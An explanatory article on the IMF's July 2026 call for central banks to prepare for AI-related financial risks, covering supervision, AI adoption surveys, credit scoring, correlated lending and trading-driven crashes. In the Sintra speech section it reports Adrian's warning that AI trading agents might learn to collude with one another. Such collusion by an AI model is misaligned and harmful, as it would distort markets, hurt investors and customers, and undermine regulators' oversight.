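# The IMF's July 2026 call on central banks to prepare for financial risks from AI

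## What did the IMF ask central banks to do in July 2026?

On 23 July 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a blog post by Tobias Adrian, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*. Adrian led the IMF's financial sector surveillance, its monitoring of banks and markets across its member countries. He addressed the post to central banks and to supervisors, the public authorities that check whether financial firms are safe and follow the rules. His premise is that with artificial intelligence (AI), trades, loan decisions and the supervisors' own analysis increasingly happen in real time, so a shock may spread faster too.

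The July post sets three priorities. Authorities should strengthen the oversight and governance of AI in trading, lending and SupTech (the technology supervisors use in their own work). They should find out where firms use AI, what those uses depend on, and which assets might move together because many trading strategies are correlated. They should also cooperate more across borders on cyber defence and operational resilience, which is the ability to keep essential services running, or restore them quickly, when technology or suppliers fail.

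### Central banks, supervisors and financial stability

A central bank issues a country's money, sets its short-term interest rate and usually runs or oversees the systems through which banks pay each other. Many central banks, including the Bank of England, also supervise commercial banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In the United States, the Federal Reserve shares bank supervision with several other agencies, and separate commissions oversee the securities and derivatives markets, so no single American authority could do everything Adrian asks for.

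Financial stability is the ability of the financial system to keep making payments, lending and trading through a shock. Central banks are responsible for it largely because of how banks fund themselves. Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If enough depositors lose faith and withdraw at once, the resulting run can make a bank fail even though most of its loans are good, and its failure hurts the banks and funds that lent to it. This is a simple case of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working properly. A central bank can stop a run by lending freely, because it can create money on demand. Since it will eventually have to step in, it has good reason to look for problems early.

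Supervisors also require banks to hold capital and liquidity buffers. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, who bear losses first. Suppose a bank has funded $100 million of loans with $92 million of deposits and debt and $8 million of capital. It can lose up to $8 million and still repay everyone it owes. A liquidity buffer is made up of cash and assets the bank can sell quickly, such as government bonds, so that it can meet withdrawals without selling loans at a low price.

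Authorities run stress tests to judge whether the buffers are big enough. They choose a severe but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in share prices, and calculate how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. In the IMF's own global stress test, most banks withstood the adverse scenario, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended it with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier (Vamvakidis and Wu 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*).

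Adrian expects capital and liquidity buffers to remain central, and he treats closer monitoring and better data as complements to them. But buffers are of limited use against some problems that AI raises, since capital can't restart a payment system whose cloud supplier has gone down.

The IMF is based in Washington and has 191 member countries. Two bodies in Basel also come up often in this subject. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up in 2009 after the global financial crisis, brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors to spot weaknesses in global finance and coordinate the response. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, provides them with banking services and research. It also hosts the committee that writes the international standards on bank capital. None of the three can make law for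 a country.

### The recommendations

Adrian works through four areas, with a handful of requests in each.

| Area | The worry | What authorities should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trading and lending | Many AI systems may react in the same way to the same information, and even the firms that use them may struggle to explain why | Monitor AI-driven strategies more closely; map correlation risks; make stress tests reflect the speed, scale and interaction of AI decisions; collect better data on AI adoption, model dependencies and market exposures; seek more openness about how firms use key models |
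| Shared technology | Many institutions rely on the same few cloud, data or model providers | Map AI dependencies across the whole system; set minimum resilience standards for key providers; plan for outages that hit many firms at once; avoid policies that steer firms towards a few approved providers or similar tools |
| Supervisors' own AI | Expertise is scarce, and staff may lean too heavily on automated results | Use AI to support supervisory judgement and never to replace it; put governance, explainability requirements and human oversight in place; invest in skills; consider help from specialised outside institutions |
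| Cyberattacks | AI makes attacks faster and more convincing, which leaves less time to respond | Expect more cyber resilience from firms; run system-wide exercises that include AI-enabled attacks; share information on threats and defences; invest in defensive AI within clear limits |

Correlation risk, in the first row, is the risk that positions or decisions that look independent move together, especially under stress. Suppose two funds hold different portfolios that each look well diversified. If both rely on models that sell on the same signal, they will sell on the same day, and a supervisor who examined each fund separately would have seen no reason to worry. To map the risk, the supervisor has to look across firms for the shared signal. Explainability, in the third row, is how well people can find out why a model gave a particular output.

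Some authorities already do some of what the IMF asked. Adrian notes that the ECB and the Bank of England have extended their resilience rules to critical outside suppliers, including AI and cloud vendors, and that several authorities have adopted the principle that AI should support supervisors' judgement. He names no authority that has mapped correlation risk or run stress tests that capture how AI systems interact.

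The requests on shared technology also conflict with each other. If supervisors set minimum standards for AI providers, the biggest providers may well meet them most easily. Banks would then flock to those providers because supervisors consider them safe, and the financial system would depend more on a few companies than before. Adrian recognizes the problem and asks authorities to balance the benefits of well-assessed suppliers against the dangers of concentration, but he doesn't say what the right balance is.

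He also says little about how to carry out the rest, so central banks would have to work out the details themselves. The July post contains no deadlines, no test for which providers count as key, and no format for the data that firms would report. International cooperation gets the least detail of the three priorities. Adrian recommends sharing information about threats and points to work by the Group of Seven, but doesn't name a body to take the lead.

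### What the post can and cannot compel

The July post is not binding. The IMF says its blog presents the views of its staff and officials, which "do not necessarily represent the views of the IMF and its Executive Board", the directors who act for the member countries. "The IMF asked" is therefore shorthand for a request that a senior IMF official made under his own name.

Like the blog, the *Global Financial Stability Report*, the IMF's twice-yearly survey of financial risks, presents staff views, and its disclaimer says these are not necessarily the views of the IMF's directors. But the directors do discuss the report. They discussed the spring edition (IMF, *Global Financial Stability Report*, 2026) on 6 April 2026, and staff incorporated their comments.

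Adrian names three ways in which the IMF can help countries act. All of them existed long before AI became a concern.

Surveillance is the IMF's regular review of its members' economies and the world economy. IMF staff visit each country, normally once a year, talk to its finance ministry and central bank, and report to the Executive Board. An external study for the *2011 Triennial Surveillance Review* called surveillance "a key instrument for the Fund's crisis prevention role". Financial-sector assessments examine one country's banks, markets and supervisors in more depth, and usually include stress tests. They are compulsory, typically every five years, for the countries whose financial systems matter most to the rest of the world. Capacity development means training and technical advice, which matters most to authorities that lack their own specialists.

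These channels give the July post more influence than its legal status suggests. If IMF assessors start asking supervisors whether they have mapped their banks' AI suppliers, and publish the answers, supervisors will have a reason to do the mapping. That decision is up to the IMF, and Adrian does not commit to it.

The IMF can apply more pressure through its loans, which come with conditions that a borrowing government must meet. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, mentions financial support "when necessary" alongside advice and capacity building in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). Adrian leaves lending out of his list. Lending would reach few of the relevant countries anyway, since those with the largest financial centres rarely borrow from the IMF.

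### From 2024 to the July post

The IMF had raised most of Adrian's concerns almost two years earlier, in a chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2024* (2024). Staff drew on patent filings, labour-market data and conversations with market participants and regulators, and concluded that the use of AI in capital markets was likely to grow a great deal. They expected deeper markets and better risk management, but also faster and more volatile markets under stress, less visibility into investment funds and other firms outside banking, reliance on a few AI suppliers, and more cyberattacks and market manipulation. They thought existing rules already dealt with many of these risks.

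The FSB followed on 14 November 2024 with a shorter list, which many later discussions of the subject take as their starting point. It consists of four vulnerabilities that AI may amplify:

- third-party dependencies, or reliance on outside companies for models, data and computing;
- market correlations, where firms with similar models and data make similar trades;
- cyber risk;
- model risk, the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or someone uses it wrongly.

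The FSB also judged that existing frameworks covered many of these, though it thought they might need more work to be complete. The July post follows the list closely. It mainly adds attention to supervisors' own AI and the set of tasks for central banks.

The IMF's tone became more urgent in spring 2026. Bloomberg Law's *IMF Urges Nations to Stay at Frontier of Mounting AI Risks* (2026) reported that fears about the destructive potential of new models from the AI company Anthropic dominated conversations at the IMF's April meetings, where Adrian told governments and regulators to be "extremely proactive", especially on cyber security. At the end of June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) set out the cyber problem at length. On 30 June, Adrian gave a speech at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, that reads like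 a first draft of the July post.

In that speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026), Adrian raised some points that he later dropped. He worried that fast automated trading would move from the most liquid markets, where traders can easily buy and sell large amounts, into markets without the same protections, such as automatic trading halts. He also warned that AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction, might learn to collude with one another. He acknowledged that nobody knows yet how AI-assisted credit decisions will perform when defaults rise, saying "the real test will come through the cycle."

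Adrian writes in the July post that AI's impact on finance has so far been "evolutionary rather than disruptive", although large investment banks, asset managers and hedge funds are adopting it at an accelerating pace. He considers its effects on markets largely positive in normal conditions, because it makes trading easier, lowers costs and helps prices reflect news sooner. It also helps lenders catch more fraud and use more data to assess borrowers. He cites no crisis that AI has caused. His main evidence on market behaviour is an IMF finding that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones. Much of the rest of the post is about what may happen.

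Adrian was also wary of overreaction. In an interview three weeks before the post, reported in Santi Pinol's *Policymakers Must Not Stifle AI*, he argued that rules that address only the downside would stifle productivity gains. The trade publication Central Banking led its article, *Central banks' AI policies must 'catch up' with times*, with his more alarming remark that policy lags behind the technology. He did write that, but he argues for preparing while it is still fairly easy.

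### AI in finance and finance for AI

The July post covers only the use of AI in finance. Much of the public worry about AI and finance in 2026 has instead concerned the money that investors and lenders have put into AI companies. At Sintra, Adrian treated these as separate questions, asking first whether the high valuations of AI firms are a source of systemic risk and then how AI is changing lending, trading and risk management. A bank that has never used an AI model can still lose money on a loan to a data-centre company, and trading models could cause government bond prices to fall sharply while AI companies are thriving.

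In June, Adrian was fairly calm about valuations. He argued that investors were still telling strong firms from weak ones, which they tend to stop doing in a bubble, and that earnings had kept beating expectations. He was more worried about borrowing by the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres. They were raising long-term debt to buy chips that may be obsolete long before the debt falls due.

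By October, IMF staff had listed an AI-driven market correction among the three main risks to global markets. Georgieva said the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds (those with a low expected risk of default) had risen from under 1% to 10% in two years. Vamvakidis and Wu added figures on circular financing, in which an investor puts money into an AI company that then spends heavily on the investor's own chips or computing services. In 14 such deals since 2023, investors supplied about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and received promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. In November, Georgieva put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt, as EconoTimes reported in *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). Her figure is most likely below $1.4 trillion because it measures the money invested rather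 than the promised revenue. The equity and debt in October's figures add up to $950 billion, 68% of it debt, which is close to her estimate.

The remedies differ as well. Vamvakidis and Wu recommend addressing the build-up of AI debt with familiar tools, such as higher capital requirements for banks exposed to the sector and limits on the concentration of those exposures. Such limits would do little about trading models that all sell at once.

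Still, the two risks could combine if AI shares fell and AI trading amplified the fall. If a large AI company reported disappointing revenue, its shares could drop, along with those of companies that had invested in it and were counting on its orders. Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*, quotes the IMF's term for this, "wrong-way risk", which means that an investor's stake in a company loses value just as the revenue that depends on that company dries up. Trading systems at many funds, reacting to the same news and prices, could then sell within minutes and push prices down further. Investors who had bought with borrowed money would have to sell whatever they could to repay their lenders, spreading the losses to assets unrelated to AI. The chain could also start inside finance, as Georgieva warned in October that a cyberattack or a serious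 incident with a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) could itself shake confidence.

Markets saw a limited form of the trigger in November 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost more than $1 trillion of market value in a month, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *IMF总裁：世界经济单腿站在AI上，循环融资一旦打晃全球金融都要遭殃* (2026). Georgieva called the recent swings orderly and thought them unlikely to endanger the world economy, so the episode offers no sign of the amplifier. But she listed the two risks together at a conference with China's central bank on 3 December. *IMF总裁：AI狂飙时代，货币政策与金融防线如何重塑？* (Ge Weier 葛唯尔, 2026) reports that she named rising debt, circular financing and stretched valuations along with cyber threats and herding by AI agents, where many traders buy or sell the same things at the same time.

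## How widely do financial firms use AI, and what does it change in lending?

AI agents can herd only if firms let them act, and few financial firms do yet. In the latest British survey, 80% of the firms that answered questions about agents had deployed some, but only 2% had deployed agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. At most 9% were using agents, or planned to in the following year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

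### What the surveys measured

Those figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers and markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, including the part about agents. The share using AI of any kind was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, though the regulators caution that the respondents and scope changed between surveys.

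The survey was voluntary. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) encouraged firms to respond by 31 July, and a firm with AI projects to report has more reason to fill in a long questionnaire. The UK Government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a far lower figure, 21%, for financial and real-estate firms, from a government survey of the whole British economy in early 2025. Size probably explains much of the gap, since larger firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as smaller ones to have adopted AI. Applying the 86% to small brokers and advisers would be a mistake.

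Large euro-area banks report about the same level of use as the British respondents, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, a speech given on behalf of the ECB's supervisory arm (Machado, 2026). The ECB gathers its figures through regular supervisory reporting, so they don't depend on volunteers. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance and pensions authority, asked insurers only about generative AI, which produces new text, code or images.

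| Source and date | Who responded | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, October 2026 | 196 UK financial firms | Using any AI | 86% |
| Bank of England, October 2026 | 105 of those firms | Having deployed AI agents | 80% |
| UK Government, early 2025 | UK financial and real-estate firms | Having adopted AI | 21% |
| Machado, February 2026 | Large banks under ECB supervision | Using any AI | Over 85% |
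| EIOPA, February 2026 | 347 insurers in 25 countries | Using generative AI | Nearly two-thirds |

Most of the insurers were still running proof-of-concept trials. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that a further 23% planned to adopt the technology within three years.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how asset managers and financial market infrastructure (the exchanges, clearing houses and payment systems that firms share) use AI, but gives no percentages. Large asset managers and systematic trading firms, which trade by rules and statistical models, adopted machine learning early. Market infrastructures are mostly exploring AI for tasks such as spotting unusual transactions or reconciling records.

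### Which AI, and which uses matter for stability

A single AI adoption rate combines very different technologies. Banks have for years used older machine learning, which finds patterns in past data to predict one particular thing, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Generative AI is newer in finance and has spread fast, making up 56% of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that foundation models, the large general models on which most generative AI runs, made up 17% of uses. The two categories don't match exactly, but the growth is too large for this difference to explain.

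Agents usually run on generative models too, and what a firm lets them do matters more than whether it uses them. In the British survey, 80% of firms used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that acted within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions.

The distinction between advising and acting is not always clear, however. One large international bank in the FSB report runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules for blocking them. The bank's fraud team must approve each rule before it takes effect, so the agent only advises. Yet it has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. If the team approved nearly every proposal, the agent would in practice be setting the rules. Fraud losses fell by over 20% in a year, though the bank can't know how much the agent contributed to that.

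JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they still do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report of 13 November. The restriction most likely applies to newer, general-purpose systems that would choose what to buy, and not to narrow programs that place orders within limits people have set. The FSB lists high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI, and such trading is too fast for people to approve each order.

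Only some uses, most obviously trading, could threaten financial stability. Another is treasury and liquidity management, where a bank decides how much cash to hold and where to borrow. If models led several banks to hoard cash on the same day, other banks would struggle to borrow overnight. Risk models matter because a bank that underestimates its possible losses will hold too little capital. Lending decisions matter because they affect how much households and businesses can spend.

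Much of the recent growth in AI use has been in tasks such as answering customers' questions and drafting contracts, where a mistake may lose a bank a customer or lead to a lawsuit but won't move markets. Machado lists banks' main uses of generative AI as IT operations, legal and document analysis, and customer-facing work, and 64% of the uses that insurers reported to EIOPA were internal productivity tools. IT is a partial exception, since a faulty change to a bank's software can stop payments. The FSB finds that banks are more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, partly because they have to be able to explain those decisions.

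AI lending is therefore less common than the headline figures suggest, at least among large euro-area banks. Between May and August 2025, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks, ten of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), those ten were about 67% of the large banks that reported having such a system in operation, so about 15 did. That is roughly one in seven of the 110 large banks that reported data for 2024. The same calculation for fraud detection gives about 38 banks, or one in three.

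### How a credit model works

A credit model estimates the probability of default, the chance that a borrower will stop paying within a set period. Lenders often look one year ahead and treat 90 days of missed payments as default. To train a model, a lender collects records of past loans, showing what it knew about each borrower at application and whether the borrower later defaulted. An algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes. Staff then test the model on loans left out of the training data, to check that it hasn't just memorised the examples.

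The traditional method is logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, *z*. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of −3 gives a probability of 4.7%, and a score of −2.2 gives about 10%. In the basic version, each fact has the same effect on the score for every borrower. A large credit-card balance counts equally against someone who started a job last month and someone who has held one for twenty years, unless the modeller thinks to add a term for the combination.

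*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks in the ECB workshops mainly used models made of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether loan payments exceed 40% of income and, if so, whether the applicant has changed jobs this year. Gradient boosting, a popular technique, builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting some of the errors that remain. Their outputs add up to *z*, which the same formula converts into a probability. Such a model finds important combinations of facts by itself, but it is harder for people to see why it gave a particular answer.

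None of the 13 banks used generative AI for credit scoring. They cited the cost, the development time and doubts about whether they could trust it.

The lender still has to decide how much risk to accept. Suppose it earns $500 on a $10,000 car loan if the borrower repays, and loses $4,500 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability of *p*, its expected profit is 500 × (1 − *p*) − 4,500 × *p*. This is zero when *p* is 10%, so the lender should reject anyone more likely to default than that. In practice it would set the cut-off lower, to allow for overheads and errors.

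At the banks in the workshop, loan officers usually used the model's output as advice, though some banks approved small retail loans automatically. Banks also meant different things by keeping a "human in the loop". At some, a person's only role was to explain the decision if the customer asked.

### Are the new models more accurate?

Part of the gain comes from using more kinds of data. People who have never borrowed have no repayment record, so a traditional credit score is based on little information. Lenders can also use rent and bill payments, or the money flowing through a bank account. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied about 250,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay later. They measured how often a model ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who paid, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The rate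 was 68.3% using the credit bureau's score, 69.6% using ten simple facts about how the customer used the website, such as the type of device and the time of day, and 73.6% using both. The researchers used ordinary logistic regression, so the improvement did not come from machine learning.

The banks in the ECB workshops said that AI had made their credit models more accurate, but Singh and colleagues note that banks found it hard to put a financial value on the benefits. In the FSB report, a large regional bank says that in 2022 its models flagged over 95% of the loans to small and medium-sized businesses that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble paying. The bank also says that over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default. The first figure is hard to judge because the report doesn't give the number of false alarms, and a model that flagged every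 borrower would catch every bad loan. The second figure includes some borrowers who would have avoided default without help.

Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026) warns that for lending and other decisions with serious consequences, the cost of demonstrating fairness and letting people challenge the outcome may exceed the benefit of a complex model's extra accuracy, unless firms automate the checks.

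For financial stability, a credit model's accuracy matters more after a shock than in ordinary years. Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, tested this with loans from a Chinese financial technology company. In late 2017 China tightened its rules on shadow banking (lending outside the regular banks), which reduced the supply of credit and worsened credit conditions. After this change, a model that combined machine learning with non-traditional data predicted losses and defaults better than traditional models. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one lender and a fairly mild shock, without the job losses of a deep recession.

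Covid-19 was a bigger shock, and British banks had more trouble with it. About a third of the banks that the Bank of England surveyed in 2020 said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*). The question covered all such models, not just those for credit. The pandemic was an unusual test for lending because government support and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting even as the economy shrank.

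### Why lenders could tighten credit together

Lenders have always become stricter in recessions, and much of that is sensible because borrowers are riskier then. The concern is that AI could lead many lenders to overreact in the same way at the same time.

One reason is that models learn from the past few years. If those were good years, the data contain few defaults, and hardly any that followed mass unemployment. The model will tend to underestimate risk, so the lender will lend too freely. When defaults rise, the lender retrains the model, and the estimated risk of many applicants jumps at once. A traditional model trained on the same years would have the same flaw, but a more flexible model can rely on subtle patterns that hold only in good times, and staff may find those patterns harder to spot.

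Lenders may also be more alike than they realise, because those that buy data from the same credit bureaus, or models from the same supplier, tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose every lender wrongly rejects 20% of good borrowers. If ten lenders' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good borrower is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model, it is 20%. Real lenders are somewhere between these extremes.

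The European evidence on this point is fairly reassuring, since most of the banks in the ECB workshops had built their own credit models, though often with outside data, risk engines or freely available software. Smaller lenders' models may be more alike, because the FSB notes that in some countries these lenders develop credit-scoring tools jointly with AI providers.

The other concern is how quickly AI could tighten lending. A lender that retrained its model every night could respond to a bad week of defaults with stricter lending by the following week. Singh and colleagues report that all 13 banks in the ECB workshops ruled out self-learning after deployment, to keep the models stable and open to audit. But even a fixed model can react quickly if it uses current bank-account data, because a sudden fall in incomes will lower many applicants' scores within days.

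An example shows why it matters whether lenders move together. Ten lenders each receive 1,000 applications a month for the $10,000 car loan above. At each lender, 700 applicants have a default probability below 8%, 100 are between 8% and 10%, and 200 are above 10%. With a cut-off of 10%, each lender approves 800 loans a month, so the ten lend $80 million in total.

Then used-car prices fall. Lenders recover less from repossessed cars, so their loss on a default rises from $4,500 to $5,750. The break-even probability falls to 500 / (500 + 5,750), which is 8%. If only one lender reacts, it rejects 100 people it would previously have accepted, but they can borrow from the other nine, and total lending hardly changes. If all ten react in the same week, 1,000 people cannot borrow from any of them. Lending falls 12.5% to $70 million, although nobody's income has changed. Fewer people can then buy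 cars, which pushes used-car prices down further, and the models' recommended cut-off will fall again.

Every lender in the example acts reasonably, but slower lenders would have spread the same adjustment over several months, giving car prices time to recover and the central bank time to respond.

Better models could also have the opposite effect, because a lender that can identify safe borrowers in a recession can keep lending to them when it might otherwise cut lending to everyone. The Chinese study gives this some support. The regional bank in the FSB report used early warnings to renegotiate loans with struggling businesses, but a more nervous bank could use the same warnings to cut their credit lines first.

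It is still a prediction that AI models will lead lenders to tighten credit at the same time. The published results of the ECB workshops don't compare the timing of different banks' decisions. Even if lenders did tighten together, that would not show AI was the cause, because they did the same in 2008 without modern AI. Researchers would have to compare lenders that use AI with similar lenders that don't, through the same downturn.

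### Insurance pricing

Insurers use similar models to predict claims. If a driver has a 5% chance of making a claim in a year and the average claim costs $4,000, the insurer expects to pay $200 and charges that amount plus its costs and a profit margin. The FSB reports that insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing fixed rules with AI in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms), sorting customers into groups, and handling claims. Sorting customers more precisely makes insurance cheaper for low-risk customers and more expensive for high-risk ones, some of whom may no longer be able to afford it.

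In insurance, the danger to financial stability is smaller and develops more slowly than in lending, because most car and home policies run for a year and insurers can't reprice them quickly. Insurers with similar models could still underprice the same risk, such as flooding, and all take heavy losses after one storm. They could also withdraw from the same area together. Mortgage lenders usually require home insurance, so a withdrawal would also make it harder to get a mortgage there.

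The generative AI that most insurers have adopted so far plays a less direct part in these decisions. One large international insurer in the FSB report uses AI to draft preliminary assessments for about 4,000 enquiries a month. Each draft takes about 45 seconds, instead of the one to three days staff used to need, and the underwriting team still reviews it.

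## How could AI trading turn a price fall into a crash?

Lenders and insurers need days or months to change course, but a trading firm can sell within a fraction of a second. A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. Adrian expects future flash crashes to come less from coding errors and more from many AI systems reacting to the same information at once. Much of the technology that makes this possible is older than modern AI. Algorithmic trading, in which computer programs place the orders, already made up about 70% of US share trading according to the IMF's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. Every step from a price fall to a crash can happen without AI, so the added risk depends on how much AI contributes at each step.

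### From one signal to many sales

A crash can start with news that many traders receive at the same time. Ordinary trading programs have long reacted within milliseconds to numbers, such as an inflation figure, but they are poor at reading long documents. A language model can judge the tone of a central bank's minutes in seconds, which lets more funds trade on the same text at the same moment.

Some evidence suggests that markets now react faster to texts such as central bank minutes. Abbas, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile*, looked at US share prices after the Federal Reserve released the minutes of its meetings. Since 2017, prices have moved more consistently in the same direction in the first 15 seconds as over the first 15 minutes. But the comparison uses only 15 releases from before 2017 and 15 from after. Researchers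 published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and traders took years to adopt it, so other improvements in trading technology could explain part of the change.

For a price fall to become a crash, the traders must also respond in the same way. Simple rules can cause this too, for example when many firms sell any share that drops below its average price for the past 200 days. AI could make responses more alike if firms use the same model, or less alike if each firm's model finds different patterns.

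The correlation ρ between two traders' orders measures how alike they are. It is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose *n* traders each buy or sell an amount *q*, and each is equally likely to do either. Purchases and sales cancel out on average, but not on any particular day. The typical gap between them, the standard deviation of net orders, is:

q√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

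With 100 traders and orders of $10 million, the gap grows quickly as the correlation rises.

| Correlation ρ | Typical gap between buying and selling | Effective number of independent traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 100 |
| 0.02 | $173 million | 34 |
| 0.1 | $330 million | 9 |
| 0.5 | $711 million | 2 |
| 1 | $1 billion | 1 |

The last column, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), is the number of independent traders whose average order would vary as much as the real group's. At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, 100 traders provide about as much diversity as two independent ones. Adding more traders hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ.

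### How a fall feeds on itself

The funds often sell to market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell and earn the difference between the two prices. When prices swing sharply, market makers offer to buy less, and liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) falls. The IMF notes that firms often program their trading algorithms to cut risk or shut down in such conditions, especially when prices move in unfamiliar ways. This protects each firm, but when many do it at once, fewer buyers remain when sellers most need them.

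AI trading could make a price fall worse or limit it. A model trained on ordinary years may face conditions its training didn't cover, and if the firm switches it off, staff suddenly have a huge number of trades to handle. But a more capable model might cope with a wider range of conditions than older programs and keep buying. The IMF describes both scenarios without saying which is more likely.

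Falling prices then cause more selling. If each 1% fall causes a further fall of *k*%, the falls add up to:

total fall = first fall / (1 − k)

The value of *k* depends on how much traders sell after a fall and how far their sales move the price. Suppose a 1% fall triggers $500 million of sales, and every $1 billion of sales pushes the price down 1%. Then *k* is 0.5, and an initial 2% fall grows to 4%. If market makers pull back so that $1 billion of sales moves the price 1.6%, *k* rises to 0.8 and the total fall is 10%. If it moves the price 2%, *k* reaches 1. The formula then has no finite answer, and prices keep falling until new buyers arrive or someone stops the trading.

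AI can raise *k* by adding funds that sell when prices fall. Faster selling also makes a crash bigger, even if the selling rules stay the same. Pension funds and other slow investors have time to notice that shares are cheap and buy them when each round of selling takes a day, but not when it takes a second.

Funds that borrow to buy shares can be forced to sell when prices fall. Suppose a fund holds $500 million of shares, bought with $100 million of its own money and $400 million of borrowed money. Its lender requires the fund's stake, which is the value of the shares minus the debt, to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If the shares fall 4%, they are worth $480 million and the fund's stake is $80 million, or 16.7%. The lender then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. If the fund has no spare cash, it has to sell $80 million of shares and repay debt to get back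 to 20%. If such funds held $12.5 billion of shares in total, a fall of just 1% would force them to sell about $500 million, the same amount as in the feedback example.

The loan contract forces these sales whether or not the fund uses AI. But the IMF suggests that AI could indirectly increase borrowing, because when competition between better algorithms shrinks the small price differences that funds profit from, funds may borrow more to earn the same return.

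### Three crashes that needed no modern AI

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage loss. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy meant to limit each investor's losses by selling stock-index futures (contracts to trade at a set price later) as the market fell. When many followed it at once, their sales pushed prices down, which triggered more selling under the strategy.

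In August 2007, several American hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily over three days, although the overall market moved much less. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, who studied the episode, thought one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash. Other funds with similar holdings lost money and sold as well. Each firm had its own secret model, and few seem to have known how much their portfolios overlapped. Prices recovered sharply on the fourth day.

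US regulators traced the crash of 6 May 2010 to a program that a large investor was using to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The main share indices, already down over 4% that day, dropped a further 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

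These episodes suggest that AI would not create a new kind of crash. They also show how little it takes to cause a crash, since the 2010 program followed one crude rule that any competent reviewer could have read in advance. A reviewer might not be able to find the equivalent rule in a complex AI model.

### Do AI funds trade faster?

The finding Adrian cites on fast-moving AI funds comes from the IMF's October 2024 report. IMF staff compared exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors can buy and sell like shares, over the financial years 2019 to 2023. The funds in the AI group used AI to choose and weight their investments to try to beat a benchmark. According to Abbas and colleagues, these funds turned over their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed ETF that invests in shares did so much less than once a year.

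The difference in turnover is large, but the funds are tiny. The IMF put the combined value of all AI-driven ETFs at less than $1 billion, a few thousandths of one percent of the value of the US share market. If they had all sold everything on the same day, share prices would hardly have moved. The chapter also doesn't give the number of funds in the turnover comparison.

In a sample of three AI-driven ETFs, IMF staff found that turnover rose during the market turmoil of March 2020. They called this "some evidence" that such funds trade more when markets are volatile. It is weak evidence for a selling spiral, because gross turnover counts purchases as well as sales. Monthly turnover is also very slow compared with trading in a flash crash.

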